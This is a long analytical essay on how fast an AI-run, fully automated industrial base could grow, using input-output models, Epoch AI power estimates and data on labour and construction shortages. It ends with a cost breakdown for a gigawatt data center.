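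The loop also needs land and raw materials. The LessWrong essay accepts that raw materials limit the core but doesn't estimate when. Davidson and Hadshar leave resource limits out of their growth calculation. They guess that shortages won't matter much, because people have always got around them with substitutes, better mining and more efficient use. But in the past the economy grew slowly enough for companies to open new mines in time. A core that doubled every year would be 32 times as big after five years. Binder argues that there are enough minerals, and that mining is such a small part of output that even large cost increases would do little harm. Land gets little attention, but a core that built its own power plants could use desert sites far from the grid.

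Finally, some government has to allow this expansion. Forethought mostly sets politics aside, and the LessWrong essay says that political barriers matter only if every country has them. Shulman and Binder argue that at least one country would give permission. In 80,000 Hours, Shulman suggests that a state such as the United Arab Emirates would change its rules if doing so could raise its income a hundredfold. Binder adds that even if the United States and China both held back, they would also have to stop every other country to prevent the expansion.

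Nuclear power is a counterexample, since many countries restricted it despite its benefits. Shulman replies that those benefits were much smaller than a robot economy's would be. France got cheap electricity from its reactors but couldn't supply the whole world with it, and no country became militarily helpless for lack of civilian reactors. A country with a robot economy could export its products and build weapons, so its rivals would be under pressure to build one too.

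This is a strong argument against a permanent worldwide ban, but it is less convincing about the early years. A permissive country would still have to import chips from TSMC or the machines to make them from ASML. The United States and some of its partners already restrict chip exports, so a few governments could hold such a country back until it had built its own chip industry.

### How large the core would have to be

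Critics say that a closed core would have to be as large as a national economy. The LessWrong essay predicts that the core, though very large, would be far smaller than today's economy and smaller even than today's manufacturing sector. That sector mostly makes consumer goods, such as toys, which a core built to make more machines wouldn't need.

Better design could shrink the core further. Robots have trouble with flexible wires, for example, so makers of electric cars use rigid metal conductors for many high-voltage parts. Refrigerator makers produce insulating foam inside the cavity it fills, which avoids handling foam sheets. If a patent blocks the best version of a part, an older design will usually work, though less efficiently. These examples make the author's reply plausible, but neither side has counted the industries a core would need.

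Even if the core is as large as the critics say, it could still grow by itself. The United States and China already have very large industrial economies, and companies there could automate one industry after another without first building a separate core. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect existing factories to switch to making robots. A bigger core would take longer to supply itself, because companies would have to automate more kinds of work first, including much of the mining and construction that now slows the loop.

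## How fast a fully automated industrial base could reproduce itself

Forethought's estimate of about one doubling a year relies mainly on a single ratio for all of US manufacturing, which can't show whether one industry, such as power generation, would hold back the rest. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organization Coefficient Giving, analyzes the economy industry by industry in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong. He calculates a maximum self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can grow if they reinvest everything they make. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it.

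### From purchases to growth

The calculation starts from input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminum smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

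A smelter uses up electricity and ore, but it also needs furnaces and buildings that last for years, and the industry needs more of these before it can make more aluminum. Binder uses companion tables for each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. The model also includes public roads, water systems and publicly owned power utilities, because private industry couldn't run without them.

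If people consume nothing, other industries use up part of an industry's output, part replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment. In symbols,

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* d*x*/d*t*,

where *x* is the list of all industries' yearly outputs. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, *A* gives the goods it uses up, *D* the equipment it has to replace each year, and *B* the equipment it must have in place.

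Now suppose that every industry grows at the same rate *g*, which economists call balanced growth. Then d*x*/d*t* equals *gx*, and the equation becomes

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. For most mixes of industries no value of *g* solves it, because some industries would make more than the others could use and some would make too little. Only one mix with positive output everywhere can keep its proportions as it grows, and its *g* is the maximum self-reproduction rate.

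### An economy with two products

A toy economy that makes only servers and power plants shows how this works. Nothing wears out, and production uses up no materials. To make one server a year, the economy must have 0.5 servers and 0.5 power plants in place. To make one power plant a year, it must have 0.4 servers and 1.6 power plants. (The figures are invented.)

Suppose it makes 100 servers and 315 power plants a year. For that it needs

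0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 315 = 176 servers and

0.5 × 100 + 1.6 × 315 = 554 power plants.

The new servers add 100/176, or 57 percent a year, to the stock of servers. The new power plants add 315/554, also 57 percent. Because both stocks grow at the same rate, the economy can keep doubling every 1.2 years indefinitely. If it made 200 of each instead, servers would grow by 111 percent a year and power plants by only 48 percent, and there would soon be too few power plants to run the servers.

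The rate can also be found directly. Writing *λ* for 1/*g*, balanced growth requires

(0.5 − *λ*)(1.6 − *λ*) = 0.4 × 0.5.

The larger solution is *λ* = 1.76, which makes *g* about 0.57.

Better chips do little for growth when power is the part that reproduces slowly. Halving the number of servers that every kind of production needs raises growth only from 0.57 to 0.60, while halving the number of power plants needed raises it to 1.0. Power plants matter more because this economy has about three of them for every server, and most are used to make more power plants.

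### The rate for the United States

Binder's main calculation covers 398 industries, using US tables for 2017. With free labor and factories running their present hours, the industrial base would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year. The rate rises to 0.85 at what Binder calls emergency utilization, in which every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization, stopping only for maintenance. If no machine ever stopped, the rate would be 1.38. These rates compound continuously, so 0.85 a year means a doubling in about ten months.

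Binder includes the robots and computing that replace people in what each industry needs. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it can work around the clock. For the AI that controls it, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. By that estimate, one server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 with its share of the data center, can replace about 130 workers. Including these costs lowers the rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

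Later steps allow for depletion, construction time and consumption. All the figures below are for emergency utilization.

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and equipment lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

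Binder's calculations for 18 other industrial countries give broadly similar rates when labor is free, so the result isn't specific to American industry.

At Binder's prices, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, far less time than the economy takes to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that outside investors could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow, until growth was limited by how fast robots could be built. Binder's calculation estimates that limit, taking into account the steel mills and power plants the robots depend on.

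In the calculation in Binder's August 2026 essay, a tenfold increase in robot and computing costs lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, although the essay says such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The cost of computing could be off by more than a factor of ten, because the plausible range of Carlsmith's estimate spans four orders of magnitude. Posting as djbinder, Binder concedes that a 1,000-fold increase in computing costs could be a strong drag on growth, but expects these costs to fall quickly.

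The mining and fuel step doubles the equipment that mines and wells need. Most of the resulting drop in growth comes from oil and gas, and little from metals. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and a complete switch to electricity would slow growth more than the table allows for. The growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Both figures exclude construction lags, and Binder agrees that a real solar grid would need more than four hours of storage. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore take closer to two years than one to double.

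### Why construction time matters more at high speed

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been used for production elsewhere. This loss is small in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, but when the economy doubles every ten months, materials that sit on a building site for two years could otherwise have contributed to more than two doublings.

Binder illustrates this with a single industry whose equipment would grow at rate *a* if it could start work at once. If it has to wait *τ* years, the growth rate solves

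*g* = *a*e^(−*gτ*).

If equipment productivity *a* is 1 and the build time is one year, growth is 0.57 per year. Doubling productivity raises growth only to 0.85, since the build time stays the same. Each further improvement in the machines helps less, and the build time matters more.

In the full model, Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The average wait for a building is about half its construction time, because the last materials arrive just before it opens, so six months corresponds to a project of about a year. Most factories take one to two years today, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. With an average wait of two years for buildings and none for equipment, the economy would still grow, but its growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

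### Consumption

People would presumably want to enjoy some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model, named after Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more of it later. Growth is then

(*r* − *ρ*)/*η*,

where *r* is the maximum self-reproduction rate, *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer the present to the future, and *η* how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Values of 0.1 and 1.5, for example, would cut growth from 0.59 to about 0.33, close to the figure in the table.

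Binder thinks competition would push savings up. If two countries start equal with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the industry of the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect rivals who fear each other to invest heavily, though it doesn't imply a particular savings rate. Binder's August essay says an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which fits a maximum rate of about 0.83 before depletion and lags. At 0.59, doubling would take more than two years.

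In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction would make up about 20 percent of output, compared with 5 percent in the United States today, and machinery 17 percent instead of 1 percent. Data centers would make up only 0.5 percent. They would run the robots and plan the work, and any computing beyond that would slow growth, as consumption does. The AI production loop, however, exists largely to produce computing. A loop that put a third of its output into chips for training models and serving customers would grow more slowly than Binder's economy, unless the models found better ways to build things. Binder holds technology fixed, which excludes such discoveries.

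### Getting there from today's economy

No country has the right mix of industries for this kind of growth. Suppose the toy economy starts with 100 servers and 100 power plants. It grows fastest with 315 power plants for every 100 servers, and the quickest way to reach that mix is to build only power plants for about 1.8 years.

The second part of Binder's series calculates the quickest such route for the United States. It uses only 71 industries, because the full set would make the calculation too slow. An imaginary planner chooses how much each industry produces and invests, but can't let consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Power and other utilities grow most slowly, because they already make up a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment for every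 dollar of output.

Binder uses energy output as a measure of the whole economy's size. If factories run around the clock (emergency utilization) and there are no construction lags, energy output takes 2.4 years to double, then 1.4 years to double again and 1.1 years for the third doubling. At present working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

With realistic lags and savings, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. For example, if the economy saves half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Savings above about 70 percent don't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Tearing down surplus buildings for their materials would shorten the first doubling by a few months at most, and most of them are homes or other buildings that people still use.

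Less investment would delay the first doubling considerably, but perhaps by less than one would expect. In a simpler model, outside investors fund an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 percent of GDP each year, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1 percent. This supports the idea that a small automated core could eventually outgrow the rest of the economy. But the model assumes that every industry can start at any scale, and a chip factory can't be built below a certain size.

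### Older methods and cheaper buildings

Part 1 assumes that robots copy the way Americans worked in 2017. In Part 3, Binder looks for faster methods that already exist or used to exist. Factories without people don't need offices, parking lots or payroll systems. Removing these alone raises the rate from about 0.68 to 0.88, assuming construction matches the fastest times builders have achieved. Binder considers this the most reliable improvement.

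Other changes are less certain. When an economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment, so cheap equipment that wears out sooner may be better. Older factories also used more workers and fewer machines, which would suit an economy with cheap robot labor. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, and uses the model to select the cheapest production method from five different years for each of 97 products. Combining these changes gives a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

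That range is much less reliable than the 0.59. Claude estimated how much cheaper designers could make each type of equipment, without measurements to support the estimates. Comparing old and new products is also difficult, because even a simple machine may have changed a lot since 1987. At these speeds, the result depends heavily on construction times, and Binder assumes that AI has removed every regulatory delay from them.

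### What the calculation leaves out

The estimate of four to five years for the first doubling of energy output assumes that machines can already do all the work in construction, mining, manufacturing and energy, so it excludes the time needed to develop capable robots. Binder also notes that early projects would probably take longer while builders learned to use the robots. But the economy may have shifted toward making machines by then, which would shorten the transition. The AI buildout is already causing some of this shift.

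Binder concludes that economists who forecast a few percent of growth must be predicting that full automation won't happen. This goes too far, because growth could also stay that low if governments restricted a fully automated economy. In a note on a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo objects that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because an input-output table can be used to calculate how much growth machines would allow, but not whether governments would permit it.

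Moorhouse writes in a summary of the interview that annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. This is reasonable for rules that raise production costs, such as pollution limits, because the 2017 tables already include the equipment companies bought to comply. But the tables contain only things that industries produce and sell to one another. No industry produces land or planning consent, so a shortage of either would not appear as a limit.

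Suppose a planning office in the toy economy can approve at most 3,150 power plants a year, ten times the initial number. Growth at 0.57 reaches that limit after about four years. From then on the economy can add only 3,150 a year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The maximum self-reproduction rate is still 0.57, but the economy no longer grows at that rate.

Averages for broad industries can also hide narrow shortages. Binder has equipment figures for only about 70 industries and assigns each smaller industry the average of the larger one it belongs to. Chip factories are therefore assumed to need no more equipment per dollar of output than the rest of the electronics industry. Binder doubted a reader's suggestion that chips would hold everything else back, but accepted that a larger sector could hide such a bottleneck.

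With 71 industries instead of 398, the maximum growth rate at emergency utilization is 0.71 instead of 0.79, before depletion and lags, so the broader categories give a more cautious estimate of steady growth. But the model treats everything within an industry as interchangeable, so a country with plenty of factories for ordinary electronics could, in the model, use them to make advanced chips at once. Specialized equipment would be scarcest in the first few years of the transition, so the estimate of four to five years is probably too short.

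Waiting lists for equipment cause a similar problem. In the third part, Binder counts the three months it takes to make a large transformer but leaves out the years a buyer may spend in the queue. That makes sense for an economy in balanced growth, where transformer factories expand along with everything else, but it is too optimistic for one that starts with a long queue.

### If machines can do only part of the work

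As long as production needs people for some tasks, and the number of people hardly grows, the maximum self-reproduction rate can't last. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) has a model in which machines do a share *I* of all tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution *e* between the two kinds of task is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how many machines the economy adds. Compared with an economy in which people do everything, the ceiling is

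(1/(1 − *I*))^(1/(1 − *e*))

times as high, if everyone can move to the remaining tasks and people get no better at them.

With *I* at 95 percent and no substitution (*e* = 0), this gives the 20-fold limit that Binder mentions. With *e* at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the limit is about 72-fold. Once it had shifted to the right mix of industries, an economy growing at 0.59 a year would need about five years to grow 20-fold and a little over seven to grow 72-fold. Engineers would have that long to automate the last 5 percent. Binder is confident that they would manage it, which is reasonable if the remaining tasks are physical and need better robots, but much less so if the law reserves them for people.

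If machines can do only half the tasks, the limits are much closer. Without substitution, the economy reaches its ceiling after a single doubling, which takes 14 months at 0.59 a year. The AI production loop can delay this while it is small enough to hire from other industries, but we can't yet assume it could grow at close to Binder's rate without a growing workforce. How long it can keep expanding depends on how many electricians and other scarce inputs it can attract, and at what price.

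## The view that slow inputs raise cost without setting a ceiling

A developer can afford a steep price rise for something that is a small part of the bill. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which slow inputs make up 5 percent, or $500 million. (The share is invented.) If those inputs triple in price, they cost $1.5 billion and the whole project costs $11 billion, or 10 percent more. In general, if an input with cost share *s* becomes *m* times as expensive and the developer can't use any less of it, the total cost rises by

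*s*(*m* − 1).

If an input made up half the total cost, tripling its price would double the total. If it made up 5 percent, even multiplying its price by ten would add only 45 percent. An increase of that size would stop many projects, but some would still go ahead.

On this view, slow inputs make the production loop more expensive but don't stop it, because high prices draw scarce inputs away from other users and encourage people to supply more or get by with less. People who think slow inputs limit the loop's growth also accept that a developer with idle chips would pay many times the normal price for a missing transformer. The two sides disagree about whether paying more would get the transformer delivered.

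### Epoch AI on American power

Many people expect electricity to hold back AI in the United States. In *AI Is Power-Hungry*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that a shortage of generating capacity may severely limit AI's growth. He cites a Department of Energy forecast that data centers' share of US electricity use could rise from 4.4 percent in 2023 to as much as 12 percent by 2028.

The best-known case that slow inputs raise cost without setting a ceiling is *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In the most advanced data centers, chips cost about ten times as much as power. If the price of power tripled, the combined cost of the two would rise by about 18 percent (from 11 units to 13). Companies willing to spend that much on chips would presumably pay the extra.

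American power capacity has hardly grown for decades, apparently because Americans didn't want much more power. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, have been roughly flat for 20 years, and they should have risen if supply had been unable to keep up with demand. The slow growth is therefore poor evidence that the country can't build, though many people take it as proof. But we can't infer much from past prices about how quickly supply can grow now that demand is rising.

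Epoch AI then assumes that AI in the United States will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than the 30 to 80 gigawatts it considers likely. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centers worldwide at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, counting whole facilities. It sees three main ways to meet the demand:

- Gas turbines. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to build more than 200 gigawatts' worth by 2030. Grid planners count on about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at times of peak demand.
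- Solar panels. Installing 40 gigawatts a year, the 2024 rate, would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Epoch AI counts this as only about 40 gigawatts of data center capacity.
- Demand response, in which data centers use less power when the grid is busiest. Power companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so most of the time there is capacity to spare. By one estimate, data centers that cut their yearly use by just 0.25 percent, at the right times, could draw on about 76 gigawatts of it.

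These add up to more than 100 gigawatts, but the gas figure is uncertain because the turbine makers sell all over the world and get only 20 to 40 percent of their revenue from the United States. At that share, 200 gigawatts of turbines would leave 40 to 80 for American buyers of every kind. Epoch AI responds that AI companies could buy many of the remaining orders from other customers. It acknowledges that the demand response figure is also uncertain, because nobody has tried demand response on anything like this scale. When PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed a version that could become compulsory, technology companies objected.

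Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will probably delay construction by months, not years. Mytton argues in *AI’s power problem* that the binding constraint is delivering power on time. Grid operators are cautious about changing the network, however much a new customer offers to pay, because they must maintain supply to existing customers. Mytton's argument is a serious objection to estimates based on national totals, because a data center needs power at a particular site.

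Some developers have obtained power without waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's company xAI rented gas generators before its site was connected, ran turbines before it had permits for them, and imported a dismantled gas plant from overseas. This spending saved xAI a lot of time, but other companies may not take the legal risk of starting without a permit.

Epoch AI's argument covers only the period to 2030, and some of its remedies can be used only once. By its figures, 100 gigawatts is about a tenth of US peak capacity. Three more doublings would bring AI's power demand to about 800 gigawatts, and the spare capacity that demand response can free up would run out well before that point.

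### Land, energy and regulation in the long run

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether inputs that people can't easily produce more of, such as land and energy, would prevent the world economy from growing by 30 percent a year. By their estimates, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold without any improvement in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, that would take 17 to 18 years.

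These figures are useful for ruling out an early physical limit. But they measure how much land and sunlight exist, not how quickly a developer could acquire a site and secure a power line and planning consent for it.

Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the risk of a new bottleneck from history. Economic growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true risk is substantially smaller and that slow inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth. A single past case is very weak evidence for either estimate.

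They reach the same conclusion about regulation. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines, to keep its industrial technology at home. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. Because AI would bring such large economic and military gains, Erdil and Besiroglu expect rules on it to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has been quite imperfect and has not stopped the weapons from spreading.

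The rules they have in mind restrict the training and use of AI. Planning rules are harder to evade, because a developer can't hide a data center from its neighbors. The English example better supports the claim that industry will grow elsewhere if one country holds it back.

### How growth slows as the loop gets bigger

The 10 percent example covers one project at one moment. If the loop keeps growing faster than the supply of a slow input, that input will get more and more expensive. How much this slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*.

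Suppose the loop makes its output from two things: its own equipment, such as chips, buildings and power plants, and a slow input with an initial cost share *s*. Let *R* be the number of times the equipment has multiplied relative to the slow input. If the loop reinvests a constant fraction of its output and nothing wears out, its equipment grows at its initial rate times

(1 − *s* + *sR*^((1 − *σ*)/*σ*))^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

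When *σ* is exactly 1, this becomes *R*^(−*s*). The expression is the output of each unit of equipment compared with its output at the start. It falls as *R* rises because each machine has less of the slow input to work with. For example, with *s* at 5 percent, *σ* at 0.5 and ten times as much equipment, it comes to

1 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 10) = 0.69,

so the loop still grows at 69 percent of its initial rate. The slow input's share of costs is then

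*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*R*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)).

The table gives both results for an input that starts at 5 percent of costs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth rate kept at tenfold | Growth rate kept at a thousandfold | Slow input's cost share at a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 91% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 89% | 71% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2% | 98% |

With an elasticity of 2, the loop keeps at least 90 percent of its initial growth rate, however large it gets. With an elasticity of 1, growth keeps slowing, but so gradually that the loop must expand a millionfold before the rate halves. In both cases the slow input makes growth more expensive but never stops it, which is consistent with the middle view.

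With an elasticity of 0.5, the same small input eventually takes up almost all of the budget. If its quantity is fixed, a thousandfold increase in equipment raises output only about 20-fold, and the input costs nearly 400 times as much as before. However much equipment is added, output can never exceed 20 times its initial level, which is the limit given by 1/(1 − *x*) when *x* is 95 percent.

This limit would be hard to detect early. A loop whose equipment doubled every year at first would take 3.8 years to grow tenfold, compared with 3.3 if nothing slowed it down. But growing a thousandfold would take more than 80 years instead of ten. So a few years of rapid growth despite shortages can't show that there is no ceiling.

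If nothing can substitute for a slow input, as with planning approvals, that input limits growth from the start, even if it accounts for a small share of cost. If an office grants 20 approvals a year, developers can build at most 20 new data centers a year, even if they have enough chips for 200.

It is uncertain which row of the table applies. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates by Knoblach and colleagues that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the US economy is between 0.45 and 0.87. After a thousandfold expansion, the low end of that range would leave about 1 percent of the initial growth rate and the high end 56 percent. Both elasticities are below 1, so output would eventually reach a ceiling if the supply of the slow input never grew. Slow inputs would therefore raise costs without setting a ceiling only if their supply grew too, or if engineers found better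 substitutes than the economy has had so far.

### How supply responds to price

The supply elasticity of an input is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when its price rises by one percent. If this elasticity, *ε*, stays constant, buyers who want *q* times as much have to pay

*q*^(1/*ε*)

times the old price. To get 50 percent more of an input with a supply elasticity of 2, they pay 22 percent more. If the elasticity is 0.2, they pay 7.6 times as much. For an input that makes up 5 percent of a project, the total cost rises by about 1 percent in one case and 33 percent in the other.

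Supply almost always responds more when it has more time. If a town suddenly needs more electricians, local ones can work overtime within days, others may move in from neighboring states within months, and apprentices who start now will qualify in several years. Manufacturers also need time to expand. Epoch AI reports that Siemens plans to raise its yearly output of gas turbines from 17 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 30 by 2028. That large increase won't help a developer who needs a turbine before then.

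Suppliers may also hold back from expanding because they doubt that high demand will last. A new turbine factory takes years to pay for itself and would lose money if the AI boom ended early. Epoch AI suspects this is why companies have invested fairly cautiously in power so far. Buyers can reduce this risk, and so increase supply, by signing long contracts or paying in advance.

In the short run, higher prices may not increase the supply of a slow input. Brennan Church of the data center developer Hut 8 told Construction Dive that medium-voltage switchgear, which controls and protects electrical circuits, often takes 40 to more than 60 weeks to arrive. One developer might pay another for an earlier place in the queue, but developers together can't get more switchgear this year than the factories can make, so higher bids only change who gets it.

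Developers can't always get other inputs by paying more. They can't legally pay an official to approve a project, and many offices deal with applications in the order they arrive. The owner of the only plot next to a large substation may refuse any offer. Governments can increase the supply of permits in the long run by hiring more officials or changing the rules, but this depends much less on price than on voters and legislators, who may want fewer data centers.

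### Paying more and outbidding others

Many data center developers pay the higher building costs. Costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas rose by more than 7 percent in a year, compared with 3.9 percent nationally, according to the consultancy Oxford Economics. An extra three or four percent on the building matters little to a developer who spends far more on the chips inside it.

The higher price also takes workers and materials away from other builders. Abilene, Texas, the site of one of OpenAI's Stargate data centers, is an example from 2026. Gadget Review's *Texas Data Centers Are Stealing Electricians From Homebuilders* reports that data centers pay electricians $35 an hour plus overtime and living expenses, while homebuilders can afford $20 to $25. Dey's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders' need for electricians* describes how Gene Lantrip, a local builder, has had to delay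 duplexes for lack of electricians. One builder quoted in Construction Owners' *Texas Data Centers Poach Electricians, Delaying Home Construction* (2026) says houses now take two months longer to finish.

Scotty Wristen, who owns an electrical firm in Abilene, trained workers for eight years, lost them to better-paid data center jobs, and now hires teenagers with no experience. In the short run, the higher wages only moved electricians from housebuilding to data centers. But they are also increasing the long-run supply, partly at the expense of the firms that lost workers, because those firms are training replacements.

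Builders elsewhere report the same pressure. In the *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) by AGC, the main US contractors' association, 58 percent of the firms that answered a question about data centers' effects on the workforce said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers. Axios (2026), citing a Federal Reserve survey of businesses, reports that oilfield companies in the Dallas district are also losing skilled workers to power and AI projects.

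The total amount of construction that data centers have displaced is harder to estimate. In the AGC survey, 55 percent of firms had seen at least one other project canceled, postponed or scaled back within six months. They mostly blamed rising costs and expensive or unavailable financing. Data centers may have contributed to the rising costs, but so did tariffs and fuel prices.

The rest of the construction industry was also weak for its own reasons. *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026) reports that spending on data centers grew by more than 32 percent in 2025, while total construction spending fell by more than 1 percent. *The Beige Book* (Federal Reserve, 2026) describes housebuilding as still declining in the summer of 2026. Data centers could therefore hire some workers without having to outbid other builders. If housebuilding recovers, data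 centers will probably have to pay more to keep them.

The loop can grow a lot by outbidding other buyers. Oxford Economics expects data centers to make up 4.5 percent of US construction in 2030. From that share, they could in principle grow 22-fold before they took up the whole industry, although they would run out of electricians much earlier because they need so many.

Parts of the loop also compete with each other for workers. Oxford Economics points out that data centers need the same electricians and construction managers as new power plants and transmission lines. So while the loop can grow by hiring electricians away from housebuilders, hiring them away from power plant projects may just delay a data center's electricity supply instead of its construction. Outbidding housebuilders hasn't always been enough, either. Axios reports that a shortage of electricians has delayed data centers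 in the Philadelphia Fed's district.

### Substituting, relocating and canceling

Developers can also switch to alternatives that cost more but arrive sooner. According to Epoch AI, small gas turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50 percent more than the large, efficient plants that utilities prefer, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for the large plants. The extra cost is easy to justify when chips would otherwise sit idle. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by September 2026 developers were turning to flexible power use and technologies they had once considered too unwieldy.

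Substitutes like these raise the elasticity in the growth formula, but each has its own slow inputs. Gas turbines need air pollution permits and a pipeline. A solar farm needs neither, but it takes up much more land. Epoch AI estimates that 2 gigawatts of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan. A substitute helps the loop most when its inputs are easier to expand.

When the shortage is local, a developer can build somewhere else. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that limits on grid capacity, permits and political support are tightening in the United States while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. The Institute for Progress gives an example from 2024, when the data center company Scala proposed a 5-gigawatt campus in Brazil for AI work that the United States couldn't power.

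Moving helps with inputs tied to a place, such as land, permits and grid connections, but not with turbines or ASML's machines, since buyers in Brazil and Virginia order from the same few factories. Relocation abroad has been limited so far. Carnegie says that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, and that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries.

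Finally, higher costs can lead a developer to cancel a project. The cost-share argument assumes that the project is worth much more than it costs, and nobody yet knows whether that is true of AI. Dwarkesh, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, put American spending on AI infrastructure at $400 billion a year in late 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track to earn $20 billion. The data centers then under construction would have to bring in $400 billion over their lifetimes to pay for themselves, and a 10 percent rise in costs would add $40 billion to that. The increase would matter little to investors who expect AI revenue to keep tripling every year, but a developer with an expected profit of 5 percent would cancel.

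## What labor, land and approvals cost in a data center and a chip factory

Whether developers can afford to pay more for electricians, land and permits depends on how much of their budget these take up. Companies rarely publish full budgets, but industry estimates are detailed enough to reconstruct rough ones for a large AI data center and an advanced chip factory.

### A gigawatt data center

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of an AI data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion. The other $14 billion pays for the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, construction labor and land.

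Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a newer estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking cost $26 billion of this, and construction, including land and utility works, costs $12 billion. The total is 14 percent below the earlier $44 billion, mostly because the units changed. The earlier figure was per gigawatt of AI server power. IT power includes some other equipment as well, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 times server power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion. Both estimates come to about $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole facility, including cooling.

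Splitting up the $12 billion takes other sources and some guesswork. Epoch AI also models a data center's yearly costs line by line, but the model has no entry for permits or legal work, and its labor entry covers the staff who run the site, not the people who build it. The *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026), from the property services firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives a fuller split. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that, in the guide, land makes up 7 percent of the cost of building on an undeveloped site, excluding chips, and contingency (money developers set aside for surprises) makes up another 16 percent.

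The last two items need assumptions. Suppose that permits and legal work take 2 percent of the construction budget, or $240 million. That is enough to pay 400 lawyers, engineers and consultants $300,000 a year each for two years. Suppose also that a third of what remains goes to on-site wages and the rest to equipment and materials.

| Item | Cost | Share of total | Share without servers and networking |
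|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26.0 billion | 68% | – |
| Other equipment and materials | $6.0 billion | 16% | 50% |
| Labor on site | $3.0 billion | 8% | 25% |
| Contingency | $1.9 billion | 5% | 16% |
| Land | $0.8 billion | 2% | 7% |
| Permits and legal work | $0.2 billion | 1% | 2% |

Labor, land and permits together cost about $4.1 billion, or 11 percent of the data center's total cost. Their share would be 16 percent if they also used up the whole contingency. If all three tripled in price, the data center would cost about 21 percent more. The labor figure is the least certain. If wages took a quarter to a half of the money left after land, contingency and permits, they would be 6 to 12 percent of the total.

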